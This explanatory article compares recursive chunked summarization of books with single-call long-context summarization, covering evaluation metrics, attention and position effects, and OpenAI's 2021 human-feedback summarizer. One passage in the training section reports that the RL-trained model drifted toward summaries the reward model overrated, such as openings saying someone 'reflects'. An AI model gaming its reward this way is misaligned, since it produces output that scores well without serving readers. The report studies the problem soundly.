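# Recursive Summarization and Long-Context Summarization of Books

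## Two ways to summarize a book with a language model

Book summarization reduces a whole book to an account that a reader can finish in a few minutes. Language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text to continue whatever text they receive, can summarize novels in two ways. A model can summarize pieces of the book separately and then summarize the summaries until one remains, or it can receive the entire book and summarize it directly. The piecewise method came first because models could not process a whole book at once. In 2021 OpenAI, the company behind the GPT models, trained a system that worked this way. By 2024 some models could process a whole novel at once, which made the piecewise method optional. The choice of method may affect how well a summary reads, how faithful it is to the book, what it leaves out, and how much it costs to produce and check.

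### Tokens and context windows

A language model reads text in tokens, each of which can be a single character, a short word or part of a long one. Google's *Understand and count tokens* equates 100 tokens with 60 to 80 English words. Three quarters of a word per token is therefore a fair average, and a 90,000-word novel is about 120,000 tokens. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, estimates that 200,000 tokens is about 500 pages, which would make the same novel about 300 pages.

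The context window is the most text, measured in tokens, that a model can process at once. Google's *Long context* compares it to a person's short-term memory. The model can't use text outside the window when it writes its answer. The window has to hold the instructions as well as the book, and in many models the answer too.

In 2021 this limit prevented models from reading a whole novel at once. For *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3 models at OpenAI with a window of 2,048 tokens, or about five pages. A 120,000-token novel is almost sixty times as long. Two years later the gap was smaller but still wide. For *BooookScore*, Chang, Goyal and colleagues (2023) used a version of GPT-4 with a window of about 8,000 tokens, and they counted a text as book-length only if it exceeded 100,000 tokens.

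Context windows then grew quickly, to 32,000 tokens, to 128,000, and to a million. On 15 February 2024, Google announced Gemini 1.5 with a 128,000-token window for general use and a million-token window in a limited preview (Willison, 2024). Google Cloud's *Long context* later listed a 2-million-token window for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

The leading models now usually have context windows of about a million tokens. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists that figure for Claude Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives a window of 1,050,000 tokens, of which the input can fill at most 922,000. For models released in November 2026, TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) reports a million tokens for Claude Fable 5.2, and NDTV Profit's *Google Rolls Out Gemini 4 Neon With One Million-Token Context Window* reports a million for Google's model, input and output combined.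 Google equates a million tokens to eight English novels of average length, so a single novel fits easily, though a series of ten would not.

### The methods applied to one novel

Suppose the book is *The Customs Shed*, an imaginary novel of 120,000 tokens. Ines Marr, a clerk in a port town, discovers forged cargo papers. A fire destroys the warehouse that held the originals, and her brother Tomas goes to prison for setting it. Near the end, Lorne, the harbourmaster, confesses that he set the fire.

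In the recursive summarization that Wu and colleagues describe, a model summarizes a text directly if it is short enough. Otherwise, the text is cut into smaller pieces and the same procedure is applied to each. For example, a novel of 120,000 tokens is too long for a model with an 8,000-token window, so it is cut into thirty chunks of 4,000 tokens, or about ten pages each. The model summarizes each chunk in about 400 tokens. The thirty summaries total 12,000 tokens, which is still too long for the window, so the model merges them ten at a time into three longer summaries, one for each third of the book, and then merges those three into the final summary. This takes thirty-four calls to the model, and only the first thirty include text from the novel itself. A longer book needs more chunks and perhaps another layer of merging, which is why OpenAI's *Summarizing books with human feedback*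 (2021) could claim that the method handles books of any length, whatever the model's window.

Wu and colleagues trained their model for this task on summaries that people had written and on people's choices between pairs of the model's summaries. Hierarchical merging uses the same procedure, but the user prompts an existing model at each step instead of training one specially. Chang and colleagues use three prompts, one to summarize a chunk, one to merge summaries, and one to merge summaries with earlier merged summaries supplied as background. When the model merges the summaries from the middle third of *The Customs Shed*, for example, it needs the background from the first third, which covers who Tomas is and why he is in prison.

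Even so, the model first reads a late chunk without the context of earlier ones, and Chang and colleagues suspected that this would produce confusing summaries, especially of novels that jump between times or narrators. They also tried incremental updating, in which the model reads the chunks in order and keeps one running summary. It summarizes the first chunk of *The Customs Shed*, then revises that summary using the second chunk, and so on to the thirtieth. Whenever the summary exceeds a set limit, 1,200 tokens in their main experiment, the model is prompted to compress it. When the model reaches Lorne's confession, it can correct the sentence that blamed Tomas for the fire, unless an earlier compression has removed it. LangChain, a widely used open-source library for building software on language models, offers both procedures, calling hierarchical merging "map-reduce" and incremental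 updating "refine".

In single-call summarization, the user puts all 120,000 tokens of the novel into one prompt with an instruction such as "summarize this book in 900 words", and the model replies with a summary. When the model writes about the arrest or the confession, its context window contains the original text of both.

These procedures form a range, because a chunk can be any size that fits in the context window. The table shows how many calls hierarchical merging would need for *The Customs Shed* at different chunk sizes, if the model merges up to ten summaries at a time.

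| Chunk size in tokens | Part of the novel in one chunk | Chunks | Calls in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | One page | 300 | 334 |
| 4,000 | Ten pages | 30 | 34 |
| 60,000 | Half the book | 2 | 3 |
| 120,000 | The whole book | 1 | 1 |

The last row is single-call summarization. With a million-token window, the 2021 rule also leads to a single call, because its first half says to summarize a text directly if it is short enough, and the novel now is. A system that reads half a novel at a time is more like a single call than like a system that reads a page at a time, although both count as recursive. A result for "chunked" summarization therefore means little without the chunk size.

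### What a good summary needs

Researchers judge the results on several qualities, and a summary can do well on one and badly on another.

A summary is coherent if it makes sense to a reader who does not have the book. Suppose a summary of *The Customs Shed* contains the sentence "Ines finally forgives Aldous for the letter" but mentions neither Aldous nor a letter anywhere else. Even if the sentence is true, the reader cannot tell who Aldous is or what he did.

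A summary is faithful if what it says is true of the book. "Tomas burns down the warehouse to protect his sister" reads smoothly and includes a motive, but it is unfaithful because Lorne set the fire. A reader who did not know the novel could not tell from the sentence that it was wrong.

Coverage is whether the summary includes what matters most and leaves out the rest. The sentence "Ines buys a grey coat in the market before the hearing" is clear and true of the novel, but including it is a fault if the summary leaves out who set the fire. Unlike the other two faults, this one can't be detected from the sentence alone, and people can reasonably disagree about what matters most in a novel.

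Coherence, faithfulness and coverage take very different amounts of work to judge. A judge can assess coherence from the summary alone. Chang and colleagues hired annotators who marked confusing passages without seeing the books, which took about half an hour per summary. Judging faithfulness or coverage requires somebody who knows the book. Chang and colleagues did not measure faithfulness directly because the books were too long for any existing method.

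### BookSum and the scores that compare wording

For several years researchers avoided most of that reading by comparing a model's summary with one that a person had already written. The standard collection for doing this with books is BookSum, which Kryściński, Rajani and colleagues (2021), in *BookSum*, assembled largely at Salesforce, a software company. They took novels, plays and stories from Project Gutenberg, an online library of books whose copyright has expired, and paired them with summaries from online study guides of the kind that students use. The collection has 217 titles. Because several guides often cover the same title, these yield 405 pairs of a full book and a summary, along with 12,630 pairs for chapters and 146,532 for paragraphs. The average book runs to 112,885 tokens and the average summary of it to 1,167. (The paper also describes the books' length in words, so a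 current model's token count may be higher.)

BookSum is a demanding test partly because the words that turn up in a summary are spread fairly evenly through the book, as Kryściński and colleagues found. In news articles, most of those words come from the first quarter of the text, so a program can do well by copying the opening. BookSum is still in use, and *NexusSum* (2025) tests a newer system on it, but many models have been trained on both the books and the study guides.

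The usual way to compare a model's summary with the study guide's is ROUGE, a family of scores that measure shared wording. ROUGE-1 counts single words that appear in both texts, ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of adjacent words, and ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that appears in both in the same order, with gaps allowed. The score usually balances the share of the model's words found in the study guide's summary against the share of the study guide's words found in the model's, on a scale from 0 to 100.

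Suppose the study guide for *The Customs Shed* contains the sentence "The harbourmaster burned the warehouse". If a model writes "The brother burned the warehouse", it matches four of the five words and gets a ROUGE-1 score of 80, although the sentence is false. If it writes "Lorne set fire to the depot", which is true, it matches only the word "the" and gets 18. Real scores cover whole summaries, where such accidents partly average out, but a correct summary in different wording is still at a disadvantage. Human writers would have the same problem, since Kryściński and colleagues noticed that different study guides to the same book covered the same content in largely different words.

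BERTScore is meant to fix this. It uses a language model to turn each token into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning in context, then matches each token in one summary with the closest token in the other and averages the similarities. "Depot" can then earn credit for "warehouse". But the sentence about the brother still matches the reference almost everywhere, so it is likely to score well. Both measures compare one summary with another without using the book. A model therefore gets no credit for adding a true and important event that the study guide omits, and it loses no more for adding an invented event than for adding the true one.

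The first results on BookSum support these doubts. The models of 2021 could not take a whole chapter as input, so Kryściński and colleagues had them summarize each paragraph separately, ranked the summaries by the model's confidence, and joined the highest-ranked ones without a merging step. On whole books, a program that only copied sentences from the text reached a ROUGE-1 score of 38.79, while BART, which was trained on BookSum paragraphs and wrote its own sentences, reached 38.71. For T5, a similar model, BERTScore fell from 0.21 on paragraphs to 0.07 on books, on a scale from −1 to 1. Kryściński and colleagues concluded that BERTScore might not suit long, freely worded summaries.

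They also tried SummaQA, which generates questions from the original text and tests how many of them another program can answer from the summary. On whole books, a summary made of the book's first three sentences scored highest. Human judges avoided this kind of mistake, but they rated truth and relevance only for single paragraphs, because the chapters and books would have taken too long to read.

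## Where each method can be expected to lose information

A 1,200-token summary is one hundredth the length of a 120,000-token novel, so both methods discard almost everything. Recursive summarization does much of this early, when the model can see only a few pages, while long-context summarization does it in one step with the whole book in the context window.

### Pages read out of context

Wu and colleagues give an example from *Pride and Prejudice* in which somebody asks the main character for "their hand". The rest of the chapter makes it clear that the request is for a dance, but OpenAI's model received only a short passage, typically about 600 tokens, and summarized the request as one for "her hand in marriage". That was a sensible guess from so few lines. The model that merges the summaries never receives the original passage, and a marriage proposal is plausible in a novel about courtship,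 so nothing at the next level would expose the mistake.

Larger chunks should make such errors rarer, since a ten-page chunk will often contain a whole scene, but some scenes will still cross a boundary. When Wu and colleagues changed only where a book was randomly cut, the final summaries varied significantly, even with randomness in the model's own writing turned off.

Changing the chunk size helps less with details whose importance appears only later. Wu and colleagues mention this problem in mystery novels, and it also occurs in *The Customs Shed*. Suppose Lorne borrows a can of lamp oil in chapter four. A model summarizing those ten pages would probably leave it out, because nothing in them shows that it matters. Lorne confesses in a later chunk, but the final summary is built from summaries that omit the oil, so it can report the confession but not the clue that prepared for it.

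Recursive summarization can also lose themes. Wu and colleagues describe small signs of growing love or resentment that are each too minor for a chapter summary but together form a prominent theme. Suppose *The Customs Shed* has forty chapters, each with 100 points of importance divided among its contents, and a chapter summary has room only for things worth at least 5 points. Ines's resentment of her brother shows in every chapter, in a curt reply or an unopened letter, and each hint is worth 3 points. The fire is worth 60 points in one chapter. Over the whole book the resentment adds up to 120 points, twice as much as the fire, but only the fire gets into a chapter summary. Running the procedure again would not help, because under these assumptions the omission does not depend on chance.

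In the illustration, a summary either keeps each hint or omits it entirely. A real summary might keep a trace of the resentment in a single word such as "curtly", and a merging model that received forty such traces could detect the pattern.

### Losses at each level

OpenAI's procedure usually summarized a book in four levels, first summarizing passages and then merging the summaries in three rounds. Suppose each level keeps a given important detail with probability 0.8, independently of the other levels. The detail then reaches the final summary with probability 0.8⁴, or about 0.41. A small improvement at each level would have a large effect, since at 0.95 per level the probability would be about 0.81.

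The calculation depends on the levels being independent, and they probably are not. A detail that looks important at one level is likely to look important at the next. In the extreme case, the same 80 details out of 100 pass every level, and the final summary keeps all 80. Repetition also helps. If a fact appears in three chunks, each with a 0.8 chance of keeping it, the probability that at least one chunk summary contains it is 0.99. The details most at risk are those that appear only once and seem only moderately important at that point.

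A single call has one step where OpenAI's system had four, but that step is much harder. OpenAI aimed to shorten the text by a factor of five to ten at each level, while a single call has to shorten a novel by a factor of a hundred, so we can't assume that it also keeps a detail with probability 0.8. In the illustration, it does better than the four levels if that probability is above 0.41.

False statements in lower-level summaries also pass into higher-level ones. Wu and colleagues expected these errors to compound with each merge, and their training procedure did little to prevent this. Raters compared a merged summary only with the summaries the model had received, so a false statement repeated from one of those would count as accurate.

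### The whole book in one window

Long-context summarization puts the dance, the lamp oil and all forty signs of resentment in the model's context window in a single call, but the model may still fail to find or use them.

A language model draws on earlier text through attention. Each of its many attention heads gives every available token a relevance score. A function called softmax converts these scores into positive weights that add up to one, so in a longer text more tokens share the same total. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) proves that if the scores stay within fixed limits, the weight on every token must shrink in proportion to 1/*n* as the number of tokens, *n*, grows.

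If only one token matters and its score gives it 1,000 times the weight of any other, it receives 20 percent of the attention in a chunk of 4,000 tokens (1,000 / (1,000 + 3,999)) and 0.8 percent in a novel of 120,000 tokens.

The model can avoid this dilution by scoring the important token higher. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) shows that the gap between the scores needs to grow only with the logarithm of the length. In the example, a gap of 6.9 gives the token 20 percent of the weight in the chunk, and a gap of 10.3 would do the same in the novel, although the text is thirty times as long. The same paper studies a replacement for softmax that can prevent the dilution altogether by giving irrelevant tokens a weight of exactly zero. The weight in one head also does not determine the content of a summary by itself, since a model combines many heads over many layers.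 The proof identifies a reason that a model could lose information on long inputs, but it does not establish how much a particular model loses on a novel.

Position may matter as well as length. Each token can usually draw only on itself and the tokens before it, so the first page of a novel can affect how the model represents every later page. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) shows that this advantage accumulates from layer to layer and biases deep networks towards the start of the input. Common ways of encoding position partly offset the bias by favouring nearby text. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) also accounts for the shortcuts that carry each token's information directly from one layer to the next, and finds that the beginning and end of the input often have the most influence and the middle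 the least. Training may strengthen or weaken this architectural tendency, but experiments have found models underusing material from the middle of long inputs.

If a model loses more information from the middle of its input than from the beginning or end, summarizing a novel in one pass would put the middle chapters at a disadvantage. Chunking does not remove the problem, because every chunk has a middle too, but the middle of a ten-page chunk is only a few pages long.

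A single call also has to select from the whole book at once. When a model summarizes *The Customs Shed* in thirty chunks, every ten pages get about 400 tokens in the first round, so the model has to write something about each part of the book. A single call has no such quota and can leave out forty pages entirely. But the quota also gives a dull chapter as much space as the confession, and the merging steps have to correct the imbalance.

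Wu and colleagues expected that training a model to summarize a book in one step would be much harder than training it on pieces, though they did not test this. The model would have to learn which parts of an extremely long text each part of the summary depended on.

### Putting the context back

The simplest remedy for the weaknesses of chunking is to give the model summaries of earlier passages. When OpenAI's model summarized a passage, it also received as many summaries of the preceding passages as its context window could hold. These summaries can identify a character who reappears, but they contain only what seemed important when they were written, and the model receives nothing from later in the book. Wu and colleagues, who built the OpenAI system, used this remedy throughout and still listed missing context among the system's weaknesses.

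Incremental updating, which Chang and colleagues tried partly for the same reason, also carries information only forwards. If the running summary doesn't already mention the lamp oil when the model reaches the confession, the model cannot recover it.

A more ambitious remedy is to have the model determine how to divide the task. Wu and colleagues sketch a procedure in which the model outputs either an answer or a smaller task to be done first. It produces these smaller tasks one at a time, so each can depend on the last answer. When it reaches Lorne's confession, for example, the model could output the task of finding what the earlier chapters say about Lorne on the night of the fire. OpenAI's system instead divided every book by a fixed rule.

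*Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) presents a system of this kind. The system keeps the long text outside the context window, and the model writes code to search the text, divide it, and call itself on selected parts. With GPT-5, the system outperformed compaction, in which a model shortens its accumulated context as it works, by a median of 26 percent across the benchmarks. These were general long-text tasks, so the gain may not carry over to summaries of novels. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026) repeated the core experiments with DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2 and reported redundant calls, broken output formats, and sharp increases in running time and token use.

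Wu and colleagues called it an open question whether tasks such as summarization can be divided cleanly, and cited an experiment by the research organisation Ought. *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (Ought, 2020) tested whether people could judge an argument by checking its steps separately. People without any supporting steps did no better than chance at telling true main claims from false ones. With one or two levels of supporting claims they did better, but the method could distinguish only some valid arguments from invalid ones. A thinly spread theme may be harder still, because a model has to identify the theme as a possibility before it can generate questions about it.

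The remaining remedy is to consult the original text again. Wu and colleagues wanted both the model and the human raters to do this when summaries were confusing or contradictory, but the short context windows of 2021 made it difficult. Ou and Lapata (2025), in *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*, added passages from the source at each merge, either in place of the summaries from the level below or alongside them. They tested this on 194 recent books, among other documents, using Llama 3.1 models and chunks of 8,000 tokens. Adding passages generally improved the automatic scores over plain hierarchical merging. The most consistent version kept the summaries and added sentences that a separate program had selected as important.

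After the first level, the system chooses passages from the book only from those it has already chosen, so it cannot recover a sentence it passed over in the first round. When it uses a chunk's summary as the search query, it tends to find passages about things the summary already mentions. It could probably correct the account of the marriage proposal, since a search for that event might bring back the original wording, but the lamp oil would be much harder to recover.

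### When chunking should win

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?*, combine the arguments on both sides in one framework. They compare a chunked system's score with the score of an ideal answer, and they divide the shortfall into three kinds of "noise":

- Task noise is the loss from dividing the task. It is whatever would still be missing if the system had the best possible chunk summaries, within their length limit, and merged them perfectly.
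- Aggregator noise is the further loss when a real model merges those same ideal summaries.
- Model noise is the further loss when real chunk summaries, with their mistakes, take the place of the ideal ones.

Each kind leaves a fraction of the score, and the fractions multiply. If dividing the task preserves 0.9 of the ideal score, merging preserves 0.8 of that, and the real chunk summaries preserve 0.8 again, the system ends with 0.58 of the ideal score. Xu and colleagues define each loss as the negative logarithm of the fraction, so the losses add. Here they are 0.11, 0.22 and 0.22, for a total of 0.55.

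In one test task, finding the second-smallest number in a long list, the design of the chunk step can remove task noise. Returning only the second-smallest number from each chunk may lose the answer, but returning the two smallest ensures that a correct merge finds it. No such rule exists for a novel, because the model summarizes chapter four without access to chapter thirty, which may depend on details the summary leaves out.

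Omitting the lamp oil could count as either task noise or model noise, because the formal definition does not specify what the writer of the "best possible" chunk summary knows. If that writer has read only the chunk, the omission is task noise. If the writer knows how the book ends, the ideal summary would include the oil, so the omission is model noise. Xu and colleagues describe task noise as dependence between chunks, which fits the first reading better.

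The division into three is true by definition, so the prediction comes from a separate proposition, which rests on two assumptions. The first is that a single strong model's loss per token increases without limit as the input gets longer. The second is that a chunked system uses chunks of fixed size, each adding no more than a fixed amount of loss, including loss from merging. If both hold, the chunked system's total loss grows at most in proportion to the input length, so beyond some length it must be smaller than the single model's loss, even if the chunked system uses a weaker model.

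Suppose, for example, that a text is *t* thousand tokens long, that the single call's loss is 0.0001*t*² and the chunked system's is 0.01*t*, and that a loss of *L* preserves a fraction e^(−*L*) of the ideal score. The two systems do equally well at 100,000 tokens. At 50,000 tokens, the single call preserves 78 percent of the ideal score and the chunked system 61 percent. At 200,000 tokens, the single call preserves 2 percent and the chunked system 14 percent, so chunking does better but the result is still very poor. The proposition only concerns which system does better, and does not give the length at which chunking overtakes the single call for any real model.

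Under this framework, chunking should therefore work better when a text is long enough to badly degrade the output of a single call and its parts can mostly be understood separately. A single call should work better when the answer depends on connections between distant parts. If neither problem is serious, the choice should make little difference.

The first assumption is the most open to doubt. Xu and colleagues tested it by asking models to look up a value in a list of random pairs. Llama 3.1 70B was right every time at 32,000 tokens, 91 percent of the time at 64,000 and 15 percent of the time at 128,000. Its loss grew about twentyfold between 64,000 and 128,000 tokens. GPT-4o made no errors at any of these lengths. Both models date from 2024, and a better model can push the threshold well beyond the length of a novel. The assumption also cannot hold indefinitely for a measure such as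 ROUGE, because even a bad summary shares common words with the reference, which keeps the score above a minimum and so limits the loss.

### The test on summaries

Xu and colleagues tested the framework on summarization, using book texts and reference summaries from InfiniteBench, a collection of long-text tests. The inputs were 128,000 tokens long. The only measure was ROUGE, which the table gives on a scale from 0 to 1. Qwen2.5 72B has a context window of 32,000 tokens, so it could not take the whole text.

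| Chunk size in tokens | GPT-4o mini | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| 2,000 | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| 4,000 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| 8,000 | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| 16,000 | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| 32,000 | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| 64,000 | 0.11 | 0.21 | – |
| Whole text | 0.13 | 0.19 | – |

Llama scored much higher with chunks of 8,000 tokens than with a single call. GPT-4o mini gained only 0.02 at its best chunk sizes and scored below the single call at four of the seven sizes. All three models did worst with very small chunks, which is consistent with the arguments about missing context. Overlapping the chunks by 1,000 tokens to protect scenes at the boundaries did not reliably help. With Llama, it raised the score from 0.24 to 0.25 for chunks of 16,000 tokens and lowered it from 0.23 to 0.19 for chunks of 4,000.

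Each column keeps the model the same, so the comparison is better controlled than most, but the prompts may account for part of the difference. Another model wrote the instructions for the chunked runs, and its sample merging prompt was to write a comprehensive summary with the important details. The benchmark's own prompt was only to read the text and summarize it. A longer or more detailed summary can change a ROUGE score by itself.

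Xu and colleagues concluded that model noise dominates in summarization and that chunking therefore helps. But they could not observe the three kinds of noise directly and inferred them largely from how scores changed with chunk size and compared with those from a single call, so attributing the result to model noise partly restates the result. The framework was more useful for choosing a chunk size. Trying each size on ten documents identified the best size for Llama and Qwen, and came within 0.01 of the best score for GPT-4o mini.

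The result was different when the models had to identify a masked speaker from a long script, a task that depends on how the characters behave towards one another throughout. Llama was right 18 percent of the time with the whole script, 17 percent with chunks of 64,000 tokens and 4 percent with chunks of 1,000. Xu and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy with smaller chunks to task noise.

Summarizing a novel requires some of the same tracking of characters, but failing at it would barely lower a ROUGE score. If a 900-word reference summary of *The Customs Shed* has one twenty-word sentence about Ines's resentment, a summary that omits the theme misses about 2 percent of the reference. A summary that turns a dance into a marriage proposal changes only a few words. A chunked system could make both mistakes and still have the higher score.

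## OpenAI's 2021 experiment in training a recursive summarizer

People can train a model by judging its work, but some work takes too long to judge. To judge a summary of a novel, for example, someone would first have to read the novel. OpenAI built its book summarizer to study this problem, and had people judge the steps of recursive summarization one at a time. Somebody checking a merged summary would compare it with the ten or so summaries the model had merged, without reading the pages behind them. OpenAI described the project as the first large-scale experiment in extending this kind of supervision to harder tasks. Wu and colleagues were asking whether people could train a model this way, not whether recursion is the best way to summarize a book.

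### From passages to the final summary

Wu and colleagues picture the procedure as a tree, with passages of the book as the leaves and the final summary as the root. The table shows the tree for an average book, with the number of second-round merges estimated from the other figures.

| Step | Input to one call | Limit on the summary | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarize passages | About 600 tokens of the book | 128 tokens | About 200 |
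| First merge | 10 to 13 passage summaries | 192 tokens | About 20 |
| Second merge | Up to 8 summaries | 384 tokens | About 3 |
| Final merge | 2 to 8 summaries | 384 tokens | 1 |

Summaries from the last two steps were usually nearer 200 tokens than 384. *The Customs Shed* would make exactly 200 passages, and its final summary would therefore be about 150 words long, about an eighth as long as the average book summary in BookSum.

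*Romeo and Juliet*, one of OpenAI's published examples, is short enough to need only two rounds of merging. The model condensed the play's 25,433 words into 72 passage summaries totaling 5,809 words, merged those into seven summaries totaling 692, and merged the seven into a final summary of 116, according to the word counts in Dynamically Typed's *OpenAI Summarizing Books*. A serious error survived both rounds. The final summary says Romeo buys poison to kill Juliet at her grave, but in the play he buys it to kill himself. The line he speaks after buying it mentions only that he must use it at Juliet's grave, so a model with little other context could easily guess the wrong victim.

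Each call received earlier summaries from the same level of the tree as background. In Wu and colleagues' example, a model summarizing pages 5 and 6 receives the text of those pages and the last part of the summaries of pages 1 to 4. When the summaries no longer fitted in the 2,048-token window, the system dropped the oldest. A 600-token passage leaves room for about ten summaries of the maximum length, which would cover the previous fifteen pages of a novel. A merge of twelve maximum-length summaries leaves room for only one or two earlier ones. Many summaries were shorter than the limit, so the background would often have reached further back, but it could still omit a character who had been absent for fifty pages.

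### Training one step at a time

Wu and colleagues started from two versions of GPT-3, one with 6 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and one with 175 billion. The training books were mostly fiction, averaged more than 100,000 words, and came from GPT-3's training data. For each book, the best model available at the time produced a tree of summaries. The researchers then picked single steps from the tree and gave each one as a separate task to labellers, the paid workers who wrote and judged summaries.

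In behavioural cloning, the simpler of the two training methods, labellers wrote summaries and the model learned to imitate them. Labellers were instructed to aim for coverage, accuracy, coherence and, especially in the merging steps, abstraction, which meant describing larger arcs and themes where possible instead of listing events. They also had to judge each summary by how well it used its length, so that longer summaries would not rate higher simply because they included more.

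The other method used comparisons. It followed *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an earlier project on summarizing posts from the online forum Reddit. Labellers read two of the model's summaries of the same text and chose the better one. From these choices, a separate reward model learned to give every summary a score, *r*. The difference between two scores gives the predicted probability that a labeller would prefer summary A to summary B:

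P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

For example, if A scores 1.5 and B scores 0.5, the reward model predicts that 73 percent of labellers would choose A. Only the difference between scores matters, so Wu and colleagues could shift all the scores so that human-written summaries averaged zero.

Reinforcement learning then let the reward model stand in for the labellers. The summarizer wrote a summary, the reward model scored it, and an algorithm called PPO adjusted the summarizer to make high-scoring summaries more likely. A summarizer trained only to raise its score may find odd texts that the reward model overrates. The training therefore included a penalty, which OpenAI's *learning to summarize with human feedback* describes for the Reddit project, for moving too far from the behavioural cloning model. The summarizer was trying to maximize

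r − β log(p_new / p_start)

where *p_new* and *p_start* are the probabilities that the current model and the cloned model give to the summary. Wu and colleagues usually set β to 0.02. If the current model gives each of a summary's 100 tokens twice the probability that the cloned model gave it, the logarithm is about 69 and the penalty is about 1.4.

Despite the penalty, the model at one point strongly favoured summaries that opened by saying someone "reflects". Wu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning tended to make the model's output less varied, so they began each new round from the latest cloned model instead of continuing from the previous round.

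Comparisons were a good use of labellers' time. Each took only about a third as long to collect as a written summary, and Wu and colleagues found that they were at least as useful for training the 6-billion-parameter model to summarize the opening passages of books. Reinforcement learning with 5,000 written summaries and 5,000 comparisons did about as well as behavioural cloning with 10,000 written summaries. With 10,000 of each, it did significantly better than cloning with 20,000 written summaries.

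Labellers usually worked through a book's opening passages in order, so they remembered more of the story than the model received. Wu and colleagues doubted that this affected their conclusions, but they listed it among their mistakes because the labellers and the model were not doing quite the same task.

Training each step separately also meant that the reward for a passage summary depended only on how well it summarized the passage. If leaving out Lorne's can of lamp oil made the final summary of *The Customs Shed* worse, that did not lower the reward for the passage summary.

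### From the opening pages to the whole book

A recursive summarizer takes its own summaries as input, so training it also changes its input. Suppose the merging step has been trained on passage summaries that repeat Ines's name in every sentence. After more training, the passage summaries become smoother and use "she" instead. The merging step now has to identify whom "she" refers to, which it was never trained to do. Wu and colleagues call this auto-induced distributional shift. It should be worst near the top of the tree, where the input has passed through the most steps.

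They therefore trained the lower steps first. The first stage used only the opening 10 to 13 passages of each book, which they call the first leaves. The second stage, the first subtree, added the single merge that joins those passages. They trained on steps from the full tree only after these two stages. They had no fixed rule for when to start the next stage, and did so when the summaries looked good enough.

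The first subtree covers at most about 7,800 tokens, or twenty pages. A model whose training stopped at the second stage had therefore trained only on the openings of books and on one round of merging. To summarize a novel, it still had to summarize every later passage and carry out two more rounds of merging.

### Ratings from people who had read the books

For the main test, Wu and colleagues used the 40 most popular books of 2020 on Goodreads, a book review website. None of them were in GPT-3's training data. Each model produced three summaries per book. Two labellers read each book and each wrote a summary, then rated the models' summaries and each other's from 1 to 7. They agreed nearly 80 percent of the time on which of the models' summaries were better.

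More than 5 percent of the best model's summaries received a 6, which OpenAI equates with the average human-written summary, and more than 15 percent received a 5. There were three summaries for each of 40 books, so 5 percent is about six of the 120. The model's average score was far below the average for human-written summaries.

Reinforcement learning significantly improved on behavioural cloning with the 175-billion-parameter model, and the improvement was smaller with the 6-billion-parameter model. If anything, the comparison favoured cloning, because Wu and colleagues reported the cloned models' results at whichever randomness setting had worked best on these same 40 books. The summaries of *Dear Edward*, about a boy who is the sole survivor of a plane crash, show an extreme case of the difference. The cloned model repeated one sentence about why Edward was famous until the summary ended,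 and received a 1. The model trained with reinforcement learning described the crash, Edward's life with his aunt and uncle, the money left to him and his return to the crash site, and received a 6.

The models' summaries of nonfiction also tended to be rated higher. Six of the 40 books were nonfiction, and they ranked 1st, 2nd, 4th, 5th, 7th and 11th by the average rating of the models' summaries. Six books are too few to prove much, but the result fits the labellers' comments about what was difficult for the models.

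Whole-book summaries received significantly lower ratings than the summaries at any individual step. Wu and colleagues attribute this to errors accumulating from level to level, but the final raters were also better informed. Labellers at each step knew only the text that the model had received, while the final raters had read the book and could notice anything missing from the summary. The lower ratings reflect both effects, and the experiment does not separate them.

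### What the readers found wrong

Wu and colleagues listed the problems labellers found in rough order of frequency and severity, and confusion between characters came first. The model attributed one character's actions to another, got relationships wrong, and sometimes called the protagonist by the name of a minor character or even the book's author. Long dialogues and unclear pronouns made this worse, and Wu and colleagues thought that joining separate summaries probably did too.

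The model's summary of Suzanne Redfearn's *In an Instant* has several of these faults. In the novel, a girl called Finn dies in a crash and watches over her family and her best friend Mo, who survived. The summary never mentions Finn. It says Mo died in the crash, then describes her attending a wedding and arranging a dance for her mother. It also makes Finn's brother Oz the brother of her sister's boyfriend. The readers gave it 2 overall and 1.5 for accuracy. A summary of Yaa Gyasi's *Transcendent Kingdom*, which received a 3, treats one man as two people. In the first paragraph, the main character's brother, called Buzz, dies of an overdose. In the second, a basketball player called Nana dies the same way, with no sign that he is the same person.

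The next complaint was about coverage, because the model often reported unimportant details and omitted the essence of the story. A summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* did not mention that he had been president. Science fiction and fantasy were especially difficult because the model failed to explain their invented worlds.

The model also tended to focus on earlier parts of the book. Its summary of the murder mystery *Big Summer*, which received a 5, ends when the killer points a gun at someone and threatens her. The best of the readers' summaries continues until the heroine overpowers the killer and apologizes to a friend she had neglected. This one example does not establish a pattern, but it shows that a summary can leave out the end of the plot and still get a fairly good rating. Wu and colleagues do not explain the tendency. Long inputs cannot be the cause because no call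 exceeded 2,048 tokens.

Flashbacks and changes of scene caused further errors, as in *The Midnight Library*, which moves between different universes. The model occasionally chose a quotation that misrepresented a character.

Some errors came from GPT-3's earlier training. *The Ballad of Songbirds and Snakes* is a prequel to the *Hunger Games* novels, and one labeller noticed characters from the original trilogy in the summary, although they do not appear in the prequel. Choosing books published after GPT-3's training ensured that the model had not seen the text, but it could still draw on what it knew about the series. (Wu and colleagues found the same tendency when they changed the names in a Harry Potter book.)

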